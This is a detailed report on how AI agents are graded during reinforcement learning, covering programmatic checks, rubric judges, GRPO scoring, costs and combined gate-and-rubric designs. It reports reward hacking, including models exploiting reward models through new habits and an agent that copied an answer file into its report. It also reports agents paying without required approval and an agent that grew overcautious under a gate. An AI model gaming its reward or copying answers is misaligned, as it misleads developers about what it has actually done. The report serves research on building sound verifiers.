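Egashira and colleagues replaced a faulty verifier with a perfect one for some of the training steps. Doing this every tenth step was enough to prevent most of the damage when the faulty verifier made training level off too early, but they had to do it every second step when the faulty verifier made training collapse. For office tasks, the nearest thing to a perfect verifier may be an expert, and having one grade even every tenth step would be expensive.

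Changing the rubric during training gives the agent a less stable target. Yang and colleagues left out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, using the same selection for all attempts at a question. On science questions, the stronger judge's score still fell from its peak, but by 16 to 18 points instead of 21.5. The method adds almost no overhead, since it needs no new criteria or extra calls to the judge.

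Baldo and colleagues added new penalties to a reward model's score instead. Every five steps, a language model looked for suspicious patterns in the responses the reward model favored and wrote a penalty for any it found. A judge then subtracted 0.5 for each penalty that applied to a response. With the penalties, the counseling model finished at 3.80 instead of 3.37, and the story model at 60.5 instead of 54.8. The language model that wrote the penalties also graded the counseling benchmark, which could have biased the result, but a different grader found a similar gain.

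Retraining the reward model was less effective. Baldo and colleagues expanded the original set of about 30,000 comparisons with about 15,000 more that favored responses without the known bad habits. The counseling model then learned to exploit the reward model through mostly different habits, and its benchmark score fell again. Fresh human judgments help more than a single correction, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites work in which repeated retraining on them slowed over-optimization but helped less each time.

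People can also read a sample of attempts during training. Unlike a fixed monitor, they may notice a problem nobody had thought to look for, as Cursor did when its coding agent began to make fewer edits. None of these experiments measured how much regular human audits reduce reward hacking, or how many attempts people would have to read.

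## What does each method teach the agent, and what does it cost?

When a training algorithm compares a group of attempts at the same task, the scores affect training only if they differ. A pass-or-fail check often gives every attempt at a hard task the same score. Rubrics and comparisons usually give the attempts different scores, but they cost more to run, and some of the differences are errors.

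### The group-relative formula

GRPO stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, and Shao and colleagues published it in 2024. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, give its central formula:

```
advantage of attempt i = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation + ε)
```

r_i is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Attempts above the group's average get a positive advantage and those below it a negative one, and a larger advantage has a larger effect on the model.

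For a group of eight attempts that each score 0 or 1, the formula gives these values:

| Attempts that pass | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

A single success among seven failures has a large effect. If all eight attempts fail, the agent learns nothing, but the developer still pays for them. An agent that succeeds 3% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 78% of groups. With 64 attempts per group, 14% of groups contain no success, but each group costs eight times as much.

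This is why developers want tasks that the agent sometimes solves. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested also including some that it never solves, because it may start to solve them later in training. Developers may discard a task once the agent passes it about 70% of the time.

Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that group-based formulas underestimate the value of success on hard tasks and overestimate it on easy ones, because a group counts only if its scores differ. If the true success rate is 3%, the groups of eight that contain a success have an average pass rate of about 14%, so a success looks less exceptional than it is.

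### Partial credit and rankings

Suppose all eight attempts at a refund fail a strict check, but a rubric gives one of them 0.8, two 0.6, three 0.4 and two 0.2. The mean is 0.45, and the advantages are +1.81, +0.77, −0.26 and −1.29. The agent can now learn from this group, which it couldn't do with the strict check alone because every attempt would get the same score.

An agent graded with a rubric learns to meet more criteria, which may not bring it closer to completing the task. It will probably improve first on the criteria that are easiest to meet.

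GRPO also ignores the size of the differences between scores, because it divides by the standard deviation. If seven attempts score 0.80 and one scores 0.82, the higher one gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single success among seven failures. The extra 0.02 might be only random variation in the judge's verdicts. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so the same attempt would get an advantage of only 0.0175.

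A ranking carries a similar risk, since one attempt comes first even when all eight are equally bad. Allowing ties and ignoring small differences both help.

### When most rewarded attempts are failures

On a hard task, even an accurate verifier can give most of its rewards to failures. Suppose 3% of attempts succeed, and the verifier passes 90% of the successes and 5% of the failures. Out of 10,000 attempts, it passes 270 of the 300 successes and 485 of the 9,700 failures, so only 36% of the attempts it rewards are successes.

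| True success rate | Share of rewarded attempts that really succeeded |
|---|---|
| 3% | 36% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 30% | 89% |
| 50% | 95% |

On the hardest of these tasks, the verifier would have to pass no more than about 0.3% of failed attempts for 90% of the rewarded attempts to be real successes.

Training with this verifier still favors success, even though most of the attempts it rewards are failures, because a success earns the reward 90% of the time and a failure only 5%. In a large group, the average advantage is +3.12 for a success and −0.10 for a failure.

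In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result. They use J for the signal strength described earlier (one minus the sum of the two error rates), which is 0.85 here. In their mathematical model of GRPO, the agent improves if J is above zero, drifts if J is zero, and gets worse if J is below zero. They then added artificial errors to the rewards while training a 3-billion-parameter language model to write Python, and its accuracy rose or fell in line with the theory.

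Their equation also shows how quickly the agent improves:

```
speed of improvement ∝ (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²
```

p is the share of attempts that are bad, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Even with a perfect verifier, a task with a 3% success rate improves about 25 times more slowly at first than one with a 50% success rate. The verifier in the example cuts the speed by about 45% on the harder task and 15% on the easier one. If the agent never succeeds, the speed is zero.

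In the model, every bad attempt is equally likely to pass the verifier. If one kind of bad attempt always passes, its advantage in this example is +3.50, higher than the average for a real success. J can therefore be well above zero while the agent learns to exploit the verifier, as happened in several of the reward-hacking experiments.

### What experiments with noisy rewards have found

Rad and colleagues' model predicts that random grading errors slow training without changing where it ends. But training time is limited in practice, so a slower run may end with a worse agent. False passes also seem to do more harm than false fails. Gupta and Joshi report that when Rad and colleagues held J at 0.3, the trained model scored 14.6 with mostly false passes and 16.0 with mostly false fails, compared with 20.8 with no errors.

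Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how much the pattern of random errors matters. They trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems with three tests each, and the reward was the share of tests passed. This resembles a rubric with three criteria. They then reversed 10% of the results in four different ways:

| What they reversed | Final score |
|---|---|
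| Nothing | 0.884 |
| Every result for a whole group of attempts | 0.883 |
| One test's result for a whole group | 0.881 |
| Every result for a single attempt | 0.863 |
| Single test results | 0.852 |

Reversing a whole group's results reverses every advantage in it. If 10% of groups are reversed, they cancel the signal from another 10% on average, which leaves 80%. With 20% of groups reversed, the model scored within one percentage point of what it scored with perfect rewards, though the margin of error allows a loss of almost three points. Performance dropped substantially at 40%.

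Errors on single attempts did more harm, and a judge that misreads individual criteria probably makes errors more like these. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a judge, a language model that predicted whether the code would pass them. The best score was 0.900 when they ran the tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. They trained only once with each judge.

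Tolerance for errors also depends on the model being trained. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, even though J was still 0.4.

Wrong answer keys are more harmful than random errors because they reward the same mistake every time. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that models trained on entirely wrong answers did 8–10% worse in mathematics than models trained on correct ones. Some researchers had reported almost no difference, but Zhu and Kang found correct answers in the supposedly wrong data and removed them before making this comparison. When models were trained to write database queries, real annotators' mistakes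 lowered accuracy by 5–12%. A check that compares an office database with a wrong target state would have the same kind of fault.

Weak tests did less damage in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. They raised the training score by 8.37 percentage points over stronger tests, but models trained with the two sets of tests differed by only 0.20 points on new problems. About half of the apparent false passes were code with real bugs. The rest were acceptable code that the stronger tests wrongly rejected. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, so larger models might learn to exploit the same gaps.

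The study also shows how to find weak tests with little compute before training begins. The untrained model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and the audit counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones. These counts predicted fairly well which problems would produce false passes during training (rank correlation 0.80). According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the tests for the 18 worst problems removes about half of the false passes.

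### Behavioral Self-Rewarding

Wu and colleagues developed a method that keeps the verdict of the tests but also learns from differences between failures. They call it Behavioral Self-Rewarding. The agent repairs software, and the model being trained also acts as the judge:

1. The agent makes eight attempts at a task, and the tests pass or fail each one.
2. The model compares pairs of attempts that had the same outcome. It sees the agent's actions and their results, but not its reasoning, and it also sees the correct repair.
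3. For each pair, it picks a winner and rates its preference as slight, clear or strong. For failures, it looks for progress towards the real bug, such as searching the right files.
4. A Bradley–Terry model, weighted by the strength of each preference, turns the choices into scores.
5. The method ignores scores close to the average and converts the rest into a number q between −1 and 1.

The final reward is:

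```
if the tests pass:   1 + a1 × q
if the tests fail:   a0 × q

where a0 + a1 < 1
```

The lowest possible reward for a pass is 1 − a1, and the highest for a failure is a0. Because a0 + a1 is less than 1, every pass scores higher than every failure, however badly the model judges. In the main experiments, a0 was 0.15 and a1 was 0, so passes received 1 and failures received between −0.15 and 0.15.

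Wu and colleagues subtracted the average of the other attempts' rewards from each attempt's reward and did not divide by the standard deviation, which keeps the ranking's influence small. In a group where every attempt fails, the best one gets an advantage of at most 0.17, while a single success among seven failures gets 1. GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, which would remove this limit. If one failure earned 0.15, another −0.15 and the other six 0, GRPO would give the best failure an advantage of +2.

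They trained two Qwen3 models on 4,578 tasks. The table compares training on test results alone with the new method.

| Model and training steps | SWE-bench Verified | Solved in at least one of three tries | SWE-bench-Live Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, 270 steps | 31.0% → 33.2% | 45.0% → 46.6% | 7.1% → 8.7% |
| 14 billion parameters, 400 steps | 32.1% → 34.7% | 46.6% → 48.0% | 6.3% → 8.1% |
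| 32 billion parameters, 270 steps | 34.4% → 35.5% | 48.8% → 50.6% | 7.7% → 8.6% |

(The middle column is also for SWE-bench Verified.)

The gains are small but appear in every comparison. On a third benchmark, which consists of command-line tasks, they ranged from 0.75 to 1.5 points. The reported margins come from testing each trained model three times, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

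Random bonuses of the same size gave 30.9% on SWE-bench Verified, about the same as test results alone. Merely giving the attempts different scores therefore did not help, and how they were ranked mattered. Ranking only the successes gave 32.0%. Ranking both successes and failures gave 33.1%, no better than ranking only the failures, and required more comparisons.

Wu and colleagues also tried two other ways of judging. In one, the model scored each attempt against a rubric. In the other, it looked at the whole group at once and scored each attempt from 1 to 5. Neither showed a clear improvement in early trials, so the team didn't tune them or study them further. This is only weak evidence that comparing pairs works better.

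The judge's agreement with a stronger model, Kimi K2.5, was far from perfect. Its F1 score was mostly between 0.6 and 0.7 and fell somewhat late in training. The judge also needed to be given the correct fix, which software projects provide. Many office tasks have no such reference solution, so an expert would have to write one.

### ByteDance's rubric for choosing steps

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, used a rubric at an earlier point. At ByteDance, they had a judge choose between possible actions while the agent was still working. At each step, the agent proposed three or five actions. The judge scored each one from 0 to 4 on four equally weighted criteria:

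- following a recommended workflow, such as reproducing the bug first
- gaining useful information
- using what the agent had already learned to plan ahead
- avoiding errors and repetition.

The agent took the highest-scoring action and continued. The researchers kept an attempt only if the final code passed the tests, then trained a 36-billion-parameter model to imitate 500 of the attempts they kept. Because this is supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, the model had no opportunity to learn to exploit the judge.

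| How they selected the training examples | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Before training | 28.0% |
| Tests only | 36.6% |
| Tests, and a judge choosing from 3 actions | 39.3% |
| Tests, and a judge choosing from 5 actions | 42.6% |
| Tests, and a judge choosing from 3 sequences of up to 7 steps | 40.2% |
| Tests, and a judge choosing from 3 sequences of up to 5 steps | 40.5% |

The tests alone can't discourage mistakes that the agent later corrects, such as trying to open a file that doesn't exist. With the judge, the share of attempts containing such errors fell from 32.7% to between 27.4% and 31.3%. The agent also finished in 32 to 34 steps on average, down from 35.

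The judge can be weaker than the agent. In a second experiment, the agent solved 48.0% of the benchmark before training, and the judge model solved 43%. Training on examples selected by tests alone lowered the agent's score to 46.8%, while training on examples selected by both tests and the judge raised it to 50.6%. Huang and colleagues regard the drop as normal variation, which suggests that the gain could also be partly due to chance.

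This judge also saw the correct repair, so it could favor actions that led towards it. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the rubric and how much from knowing the answer.

### What a task costs

Most of the people who discussed prices with Barber and Denain said a task costs $200 to $2,000. In rare cases, a complex software task can cost $20,000. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures per quarter, and exclusive rights cost about four to five times as much as shared ones. Barber and Denain don't give separate prices for tasks with programmatic checks and tasks with rubrics.

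Expert pay probably explains much of the range. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists the rates that platforms advertise for this work, which ranged from $24 to $300 an hour for law, medicine and finance on December 4, 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes a higher rate for attorneys. At $300 an hour, $2,000 pays for less than seven hours of work, including any review.

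The environment is a separate expense. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a copy of a website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put a high-quality copy of a complicated product such as Slack at about $300,000. If each environment supported 200 tasks, the website copy would add about $100 per task and the more complicated copy about $1,500.

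Running the agent can cost more than writing the task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated the cost of attempts that each produce 500,000 tokens, at $15 per million tokens and with 64 attempts per task:

```
500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 × 64 = $480 per training run
$480 × 5 training runs          = $2,400 per task
```

Barber and Denain cite the $2,400 as an estimate of current spending, but Erdil and colleagues gave it in August 2025 as a projection for a year later. The attempts they saw then averaged about 100,000 tokens, which gives $480 per task over five runs. They also used the price customers paid for Grok 4, and a developer running its own model may pay less.

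Erdil and colleagues argue that spending $100 on a task makes little sense if the computing costs $2,400. Their company, Mechanize, builds such tasks, so it benefits if developers spend more on them. They predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task, but most of the prices in Barber and Denain's later interviews are lower. Still, if 30% of tasks were broken, as OpenAI estimates for SWE-Bench Pro, and taught the agent nothing, they would waste an average of $720 of computing per task at the projected cost of $2,400.

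### What scoring costs

With 64 attempts in each of five training runs, the verifier must score 320 attempts per task. The table multiplies that number by prices from earlier experiments. The price for the programmatic check is based on an assumed minute on a processor core that costs five cents an hour.

| Verifier | Cost per attempt | Cost for 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Programmatic check | less than $0.01 | about $0.30 |
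| Claude Opus 4.8, reading the agent's record and five screenshots | $0.10 | about $31 |
| Gandalf with Gemini 3 Flash, inspecting files for a long banking rubric | $0.41 | about $131 |
| Professional reviewing a deliverable, as in GDPval | $86 | about $27,500 |

Generating the attempts costs $2,400. Either judge is affordable by comparison, but having a professional review every attempt is not. The GDPval figure assumes pay of about $47 an hour, and at $300 an hour each review would cost $545.

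Nearly all the cost of a programmatic check is in writing and testing it, because running it costs almost nothing. That cost matters less the more often a developer reuses the task, whereas a judge's cost grows with every attempt it grades.

Buying 5,000 judgments to train a reward model would cost $430,000 at GDPval's price. Spread over 1,000 tasks, that would add $430 per task. Running the reward model would cost extra.

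### How much scoring delays training

Slow scoring can also leave expensive processors idle. Wu and colleagues' method needs 20 comparisons when all eight attempts at a task fail, and it made training take 19.86% longer. Their runs lasted six to eight days on at least 64 graphics processors, so this added about a day. The extra time may have been worthwhile, since the smaller model scored 33.2% after 270 steps with the method, compared with 32.1% after 400 steps without it.

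Using a model only where a simple check is likely to be wrong takes less time. Gupta and Joshi describe TinyV, a system for mathematics in which a small model reconsiders only the answers that a rule has rejected. TinyV raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by 6%. Another combination of rules and a model raised accuracy by 2.3 points but took 25.7% more time.

Human review would take far longer, regardless of budget. At GDPval's average of 109 minutes per review, it would add about 30 days of waiting to a run of 400 steps, even if the developer had enough experts to review all the attempts in each step at once.

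## Which tasks suit which method, and how are the methods combined?

Having professionals score every attempt costs too much for training, so for most tasks the choice is between code, a judge with a rubric, and a mixture of the two. The answers to five questions about the task largely determine which is best:

- Does the final state show whether the agent succeeded?
- Are there many valid results?
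- Does quality vary among correct results?
- Could the agent do harm that nobody thought to list?
- Do experts agree on what counts as good work?

### How the answers affect the choice

If the final state shows whether the agent succeeded, code can usually grade the attempt. But the final state may not record the order of events. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on 50 banking tasks, some of which require approval before a payment. On nine such tasks, agents broke the approval rule in 41 of the 255 attempts in which they paid, usually by paying without prior approval. The final balances can still be right if approval comes after the payment, so a check of this rule has to read the log too.

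When a task has many valid results, code that accepts only one of them will fail good work. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) graded different professional analysts' valuations of the same company against one another, and the median score was 0.33. Even with tolerances four times as wide, a third of the pairs scored below 0.70. Code can still grade such work if it accepts a range of values. Lu and colleagues based their ranges on 1,001 professional valuations.

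A pass-or-fail check gives all correct results the same score, even when their quality varies. Ranking them requires a rubric, a comparison, or a measurable feature that reliably correlates with quality.

Comparing all the records before and after an attempt catches harm that nobody listed in advance, but only if the change lasts until the end. *NFTBench* (2026) tests agents that handle digital tokens, where an agent can give another account permission to move the owner's tokens and later withdraw it. A grader that checked only the final state accepted 63 of 3,195 attempts that the full grader rejected, 43 of them because of forbidden permissions. A grader that compared the start with the end still accepted 23. In 16 of those, the agent had carried out only part of a request that it should have completed entirely or not at all.

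Expert disagreement limits every method. Anthropic advises that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passes. The two bankers in Dücker and colleagues' study agreed on 92.1% of criteria, but experts agree less about research reports. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts agreed on 71.4% of choices between two reports, with a kappa of about 0.50 for law and 0.35 for the arts. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), agreement was only 55.0%, though experts could also declare a tie, which gave them more ways to disagree.

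When criteria are vague, people may be more consistent when comparing items than when scoring them. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found this for experts judging paintings. The advantage of comparing was largest for overall impression and smallest for color.

### Six kinds of work

The answers suggest a different main grader for each of six common kinds of work.

| Work | Main grader | Useful additions |
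|---|---|---|
| Record-keeping through tools | Code that compares records before and after | Checks of the order of steps, and a rubric for messages |
| Coding | Software tests | A rubric for readability and scope |
| Computer use | Code that reads files and settings, and accepts several results | A judge for appearance and wording |
| Financial and legal documents | An expert's rubric, with exact items turned into code | Gates for critical figures and clauses, and ranges for matters of judgment |
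| Research reports | A rubric for coverage and reasoning | Checks of facts and citations, and expert comparisons |
| Design and writing | Comparisons | Code for fixed requirements, and a rubric for the brief |

In record-keeping, a check has to be detailed enough to catch errors that cancel out. In one of Rupawalla's tasks, every attempt distributed exactly $40,000 among three partners, but in 15 of the 32 attempts the agent gave one partner $165 too much and the others too little. A check of only the total would have passed all 32. Not every developer relies on code for such work. Scale AI's documentation lists file comparisons and rules for desktop tasks, but a model judge and a rubric for tasks that agents carry out through tool calls.

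For coding, tests should determine most of the grade. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of 100 programming tasks, only ten tasks have criteria that a model judges, and these criteria make up 0.85% of the total weight. The researchers kept the share low because they worried about bias and reliability. A rubric can still add information. Raghavendra and colleagues found that combining agent-written tests with rubrics to choose among patches could work better than using either alone.

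Grading computer-use tasks requires code that accepts any reasonable result, and a model to judge what code can't assess. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), XLANG Lab's own account of its benchmark, a model's judgments contribute 11.53% of the total score and never more than half of the score for any one task. The model answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether an edited image meets the visual requirements. The developers accepted a question only if several judge models answered it correctly on labeled examples.

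Financial documents mix facts with judgment. Lu and colleagues divide a financial model's grade into 56 items. Code checks 29 of them, such as whether the balance sheet balances, a judge assesses 23, and numerical rules, including ranges, cover the other four. For research reports, Anthropic suggests separate checks that the sources support the claims, that the report includes the key facts, and that the sources are authoritative. A judge can also assess whether the report is coherent and complete.

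Design and writing depend most on taste. For *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026), professionals chose between pairs of outputs without a preset rubric and explained their choices. Code can still test some requirements, such as whether a web page loads and whether its text has enough contrast.

### Scale AI's study of verifiers

*Who Grades the Graders*, a Scale AI study by Shi, Sharma and colleagues published on September 2, 2026, tested how well code and judges grade computer use. It examined verifiers for 38 of the company's own office tasks, in fields such as finance, law and engineering, and for tasks from OSWorld 2.0. Scale sells training environments of this kind and reports that they feature in nearly half of its new data training projects, so it benefits if developers conclude that standard checks aren't good enough.

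Shi and colleagues criticize two OSWorld 2.0 tasks. In task 10, the agent reads emails, finds an approval letter among decoys and compiles a checklist from ten files. The check compares the result with a reference file and gives 0 or 1, so an agent that completes most of the steps but not all gets no credit. One of the best models scored 0, while two weaker models scored 1. In task 18, the agent schedules a meeting by email and calendar, and a small difference in formatting or timing reduces the score to zero.

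These two tasks don't show how common the faults are. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, tasks average 27.25 checkpoints, so a single comparison isn't typical. The developers also tested each task for correct work that scored too low and for ways to earn credit without doing the work. For example, a check that tests only the stops on a walking route would accept a driving route.

Shi and colleagues list these strengths and weaknesses:

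| | Programmatic checks | Judge with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths | Consistent and cheap, and an agent can't talk them into a pass | Covers layout, reasoning and nuance, and gives partial credit naturally |
| Weaknesses | Miss whatever nobody wrote a check for, can't assess appearance, reject valid alternatives, and restrict which tasks developers can set | Inconsistent, slow and expensive in training, and may need special software to read some files |
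| Typical errors | False fails on what they check, false passes on what they don't | Credit for work the judge couldn't verify |

A judge gave three identical copies of an output scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175, while code gave all three the same score.

The judge also made errors when it received only part of the work. It gave a correct financial memo 0.5 because the text-extraction software had left out the charts. Yet it marked the chart items as correct, even though its output stated that it couldn't verify them. After Shi and colleagues added a model that could read the charts, the memo scored 0.98. The new setup also caught a chart in another agent's work that showed a loss as a gain, and lowered that work's score to 0.35.

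When Shi and colleagues compared their code with the judge on the same outputs, the code passed 99.5% of the items that the judge passed. Code that passed everything would have scored 100% on this measure, so the result doesn't show that the code caught errors.

### The planted error

Shi and colleagues then tested whether their programmatic verifiers caught errors. Coding models had written 603 of the verifiers, and each of these gave its reference answer full marks. For 38 tasks, the researchers changed the most important number in the document, an error that would make it useless in practice. None of the 38 verifiers failed the altered document. Twenty-five gave it full marks, and the other 13 detected the error but lowered the score by only 0.4% to 10.7%.

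The 13 had little effect because each verifier averaged many items. If everything else is right, one failed item costs:

```
loss = weight of the failed item / total weight
```

When all rubric items have equal weight, a wrong number that fails one item lowers the score by 5 percentage points on a 20-item rubric and by 0.4 points on a 250-item rubric. Unequal weights may not help enough. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) grades financial spreadsheets on up to 129 criteria and gives the highest weight, 10.36%, to the accuracy of the final calculation. A spreadsheet could fail that criterion and still score about 90%.

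In GRPO training, even a small deduction matters if the attempts are otherwise equal, because GRPO ignores the size of the differences between scores. But attempts usually differ in other ways, so if the deduction for a wrong headline figure is small, a document with that error and slightly better formatting could outscore a correct one.

Carefully written code can do much better. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *DocOps*, wrote checks for 210 tasks with spreadsheets, slides and other office documents. They planted 180 errors in correct files, and the checks caught 174. The checks also agreed with a human reviewer on 122 of 128 verdicts. The checks gave a pass or a fail, so an error could not be hidden in an average score. Some of the planted errors were also obvious, such as missing or corrupted files, whereas Scale changed a single number.

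A check that tests only whether a document is consistent can also miss a wrong number. If it compares a total with the sum of a column, a wrong number in the column changes both and the check still passes. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) describes fixing this by comparing the results with known correct values, then introducing a mismatch to confirm that the check fails.

Developers can also plant errors by leaving work incomplete. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, tested benchmarks' own verifiers this way. For customer-service tasks, they removed the last database change from an agent's attempt, and for coding tasks, they removed one added line from a correct patch. They also point out that refunds come with duties the instruction may not mention, such as getting the customer's confirmation first. A developer who plants errors only in what the instruction mentions would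 not test whether the verifier notices when an agent skips these duties.

A check that catches all 30 of 30 planted errors could still miss up to about 10% of similar errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) therefore recommends using the upper end of the plausible range for the error rate when deciding whether a system is reliable enough.

### Scale's combined procedure

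Shi and colleagues recommend combining the methods as follows:

1. Professionals write a rubric for the task.
2. The developer turns every item that code can judge accurately into code.
3. A judge grades the remaining items, after an expert has confirmed that it sees the full work, including charts and layout.
4. The most important facts become hard gates, while the other items give partial credit.
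5. The developer plants an error in the work and confirms that the score drops before using the grader.

Shi and colleagues also recommend grading the work itself instead of its resemblance to a reference file. In one task, the agent had to turn messy data into a spreadsheet, a report and slides. The original grader gave most of the credit for matching expected files, and it credited the same figures in all three. The revised grader recalculates the results from what the agent submitted and counts each figure once. In another task, an agent opened the answer file and copied it into its report. They treat this as cheating by the agent, separate from any weakness in the rubric, and look for evidence of it in the trajectory.

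OpenEnv's *Rubrics*, a guide to the shared interface for environments, describes ready-made parts for combining graders. It uses "rubric" for any part of a reward, including plain code. One part gives zero if a score falls below a threshold, another runs graders in order and stops at the first zero, and a third calculates a weighted average. Running the checks that need little compute first avoids using a judge on attempts that have already failed.

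### Choosing the gates

A gate can set the score to zero or only cap it. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, gives zero if any mandatory criterion fails, on the grounds that a contract review that misses the liability clause is harmful however well the rest reads. Lu and colleagues cap the score instead. One financial model met 96% of its criteria, but its balance sheet did not balance in any of the five forecast years. Averaging would have given it 60 out of 100, but the gate capped it at 40.

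Gates that set a failing attempt's score to zero can remove most of the partial credit. Bank-World has gates in every task, and only 130 of its 1,600 attempts earned a score between zero and full marks. With so few partial scores, many groups of attempts would have identical scores in training. A gate that caps the score instead preserves the differences between attempts that score below the cap. Whether a gate gives zero or a cap, it makes sense to use it only for faults that make the work unusable.

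### The refund, graded by a gate and a rubric

For the lamp and the shade, the check of the payment records can act as the gate. It gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the final score is:

```
score = gate × rubric score
```

| Attempt | Gate | Rubric score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: right refund, wrong date | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B: right refund, right message | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C: refunds both items | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

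The combined grade ranks all three attempts correctly. It also fixes the earlier training problem, where the group contained A, C and two poor attempts that each scored 0.4 on the rubric. The poor attempts met only two of the five criteria, so they must have got some part of the refund wrong, and the gate gives them zero, as it does C. The group's average is 0.2, so the algorithm makes A's choices more likely and C's less likely. But C now scores the same as the two poor attempts, even though its message was right.

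Three of the five rubric criteria repeat what the gate already checks, so any attempt that passes the gate scores at least 0.6. If the developer removed those three and graded only the message, A would score 0.5 instead of 0.8, and the difference between A and B would widen.

The gate also makes the check's mistakes more serious. Attempt D sent two refunds of $43, and the check fails it even if the shop allows multiple payments. Under the combined grade, D then scores zero however good its message is. The developer therefore needs to test the gate on correct attempts as well as on planted errors, such as a refund to the wrong card, a change to another customer's order, and a message with the wrong date. The first two errors should give zero, and the third should lower the rubric score.

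Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Change*, used a reward of this kind to train an agent that tutors students and records their progress. Before training, the content of the agent's work was good enough in 169 of 180 attempts, but it failed 77 of those 169 for other reasons, mostly mistakes with the records. In one attempt, it wrote an accurate handout on conditional probability and then logged a learning event, which automatically updated the student's profile even though the student had done no work.

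```
if the agent made a forbidden change:   reward = 0
otherwise:                              reward = 0.35 × T + 0.35 × P + 0.30 × J
```

T is the share of required actions the agent completed, P is the share of procedural rules it followed, and J is a judge's score for the content. Code calculates T and P from copies of the records taken before and after every action, so it also detects changes the agent later reverses. The judge runs only if the agent passes the gate, and it grades the saved work rather than the agent's description of it.

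After 250 training steps, the share of fully successful attempts rose from 51.5% to 80.7%, weighted by type of task. The content was about as good as before, so nearly all of the gain came from handling records and procedures better. Wang and colleagues did not train an agent without the gate, so the result doesn't show how much the gate contributed.

The agent improved most on explanation tasks, where it should leave the student's profile unchanged, going from 13 successes in 30 to 30 in 30. On feedback about a student's work, which requires some changes but not others, it stayed at 12 in 30. Scheduling and profile updates each fell from 6 in 6 to 4 in 6. These last two samples are tiny, but the pattern suggests that a gate against harmful changes can make an agent too cautious. Training tasks therefore also need to penalize failing to make a necessary change.

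### Human comparisons as an audit

A gate and a rubric cover only what somebody thought to include, so a developer also needs people to look at the whole attempt. In the refund task, reviewers would see the records and messages from two attempts, without the scores, and choose the better one. If both attempts score 1.0 but reviewers consistently prefer one because the other's message invents a returns policy, the developer would add a penalty for false claims.

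*FigmaEval* (2026) uses this kind of audit for interface design. Professional designers choose between two submissions for the same task, and the researchers calculate how often the rubric gives the designers' choice the higher score. They also compare the rubric's ranking of models with the designers' ranking, because a rubric can rank models correctly on average while often misjudging individual designs.

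Choubey, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, used experts to decide which automatic measures could be part of the reward. Their small model designs web pages. Its reward combines gates with measurements of the page, rubric scores and comparisons between attempts by model judges. The experts' choices never enter the reward directly. Each automatic measure had to pass four tests:

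- it agrees with the experts on at least 85% of pairs
- it falls when the researchers plant a flaw and recovers when they repair it, in at least 90% of cases
- it prefers a page built to exploit it over a page the experts preferred in at most 20% of cases
- it gives the same result at least 90% of the time when repeated.

Only 7 of the 16 page measurements and 6 of the 10 rubric categories passed. Experts preferred the trained model's pages to the original model's in 60% of blind comparisons, but the trained model's pages for different briefs were slightly more alike than the original's.

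This kind of audit needs far fewer human choices than training does. Choubey and colleagues calculate that about 385 pairs are enough to estimate an agreement rate to within five percentage points. At five minutes per pair, that would take about 32 hours, which is less than the time needed to compare the attempts from a single training step in the earlier example. They also repeat the audit during training. If the judges' scores for an environment keep rising but the scores from experts or a held-out judge don't, they pause that environment until a person has reviewed it.

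## What do developers prefer, and what is their disagreement about?

Few developers use only one grading method, so they disagree mostly about which to start with. Some begin with programmatic checks, some with an expert's rubric and some with human comparisons. One investor argues that environments built on human opinion will always be possible to game, whichever grader they use.

### Code wherever it can decide

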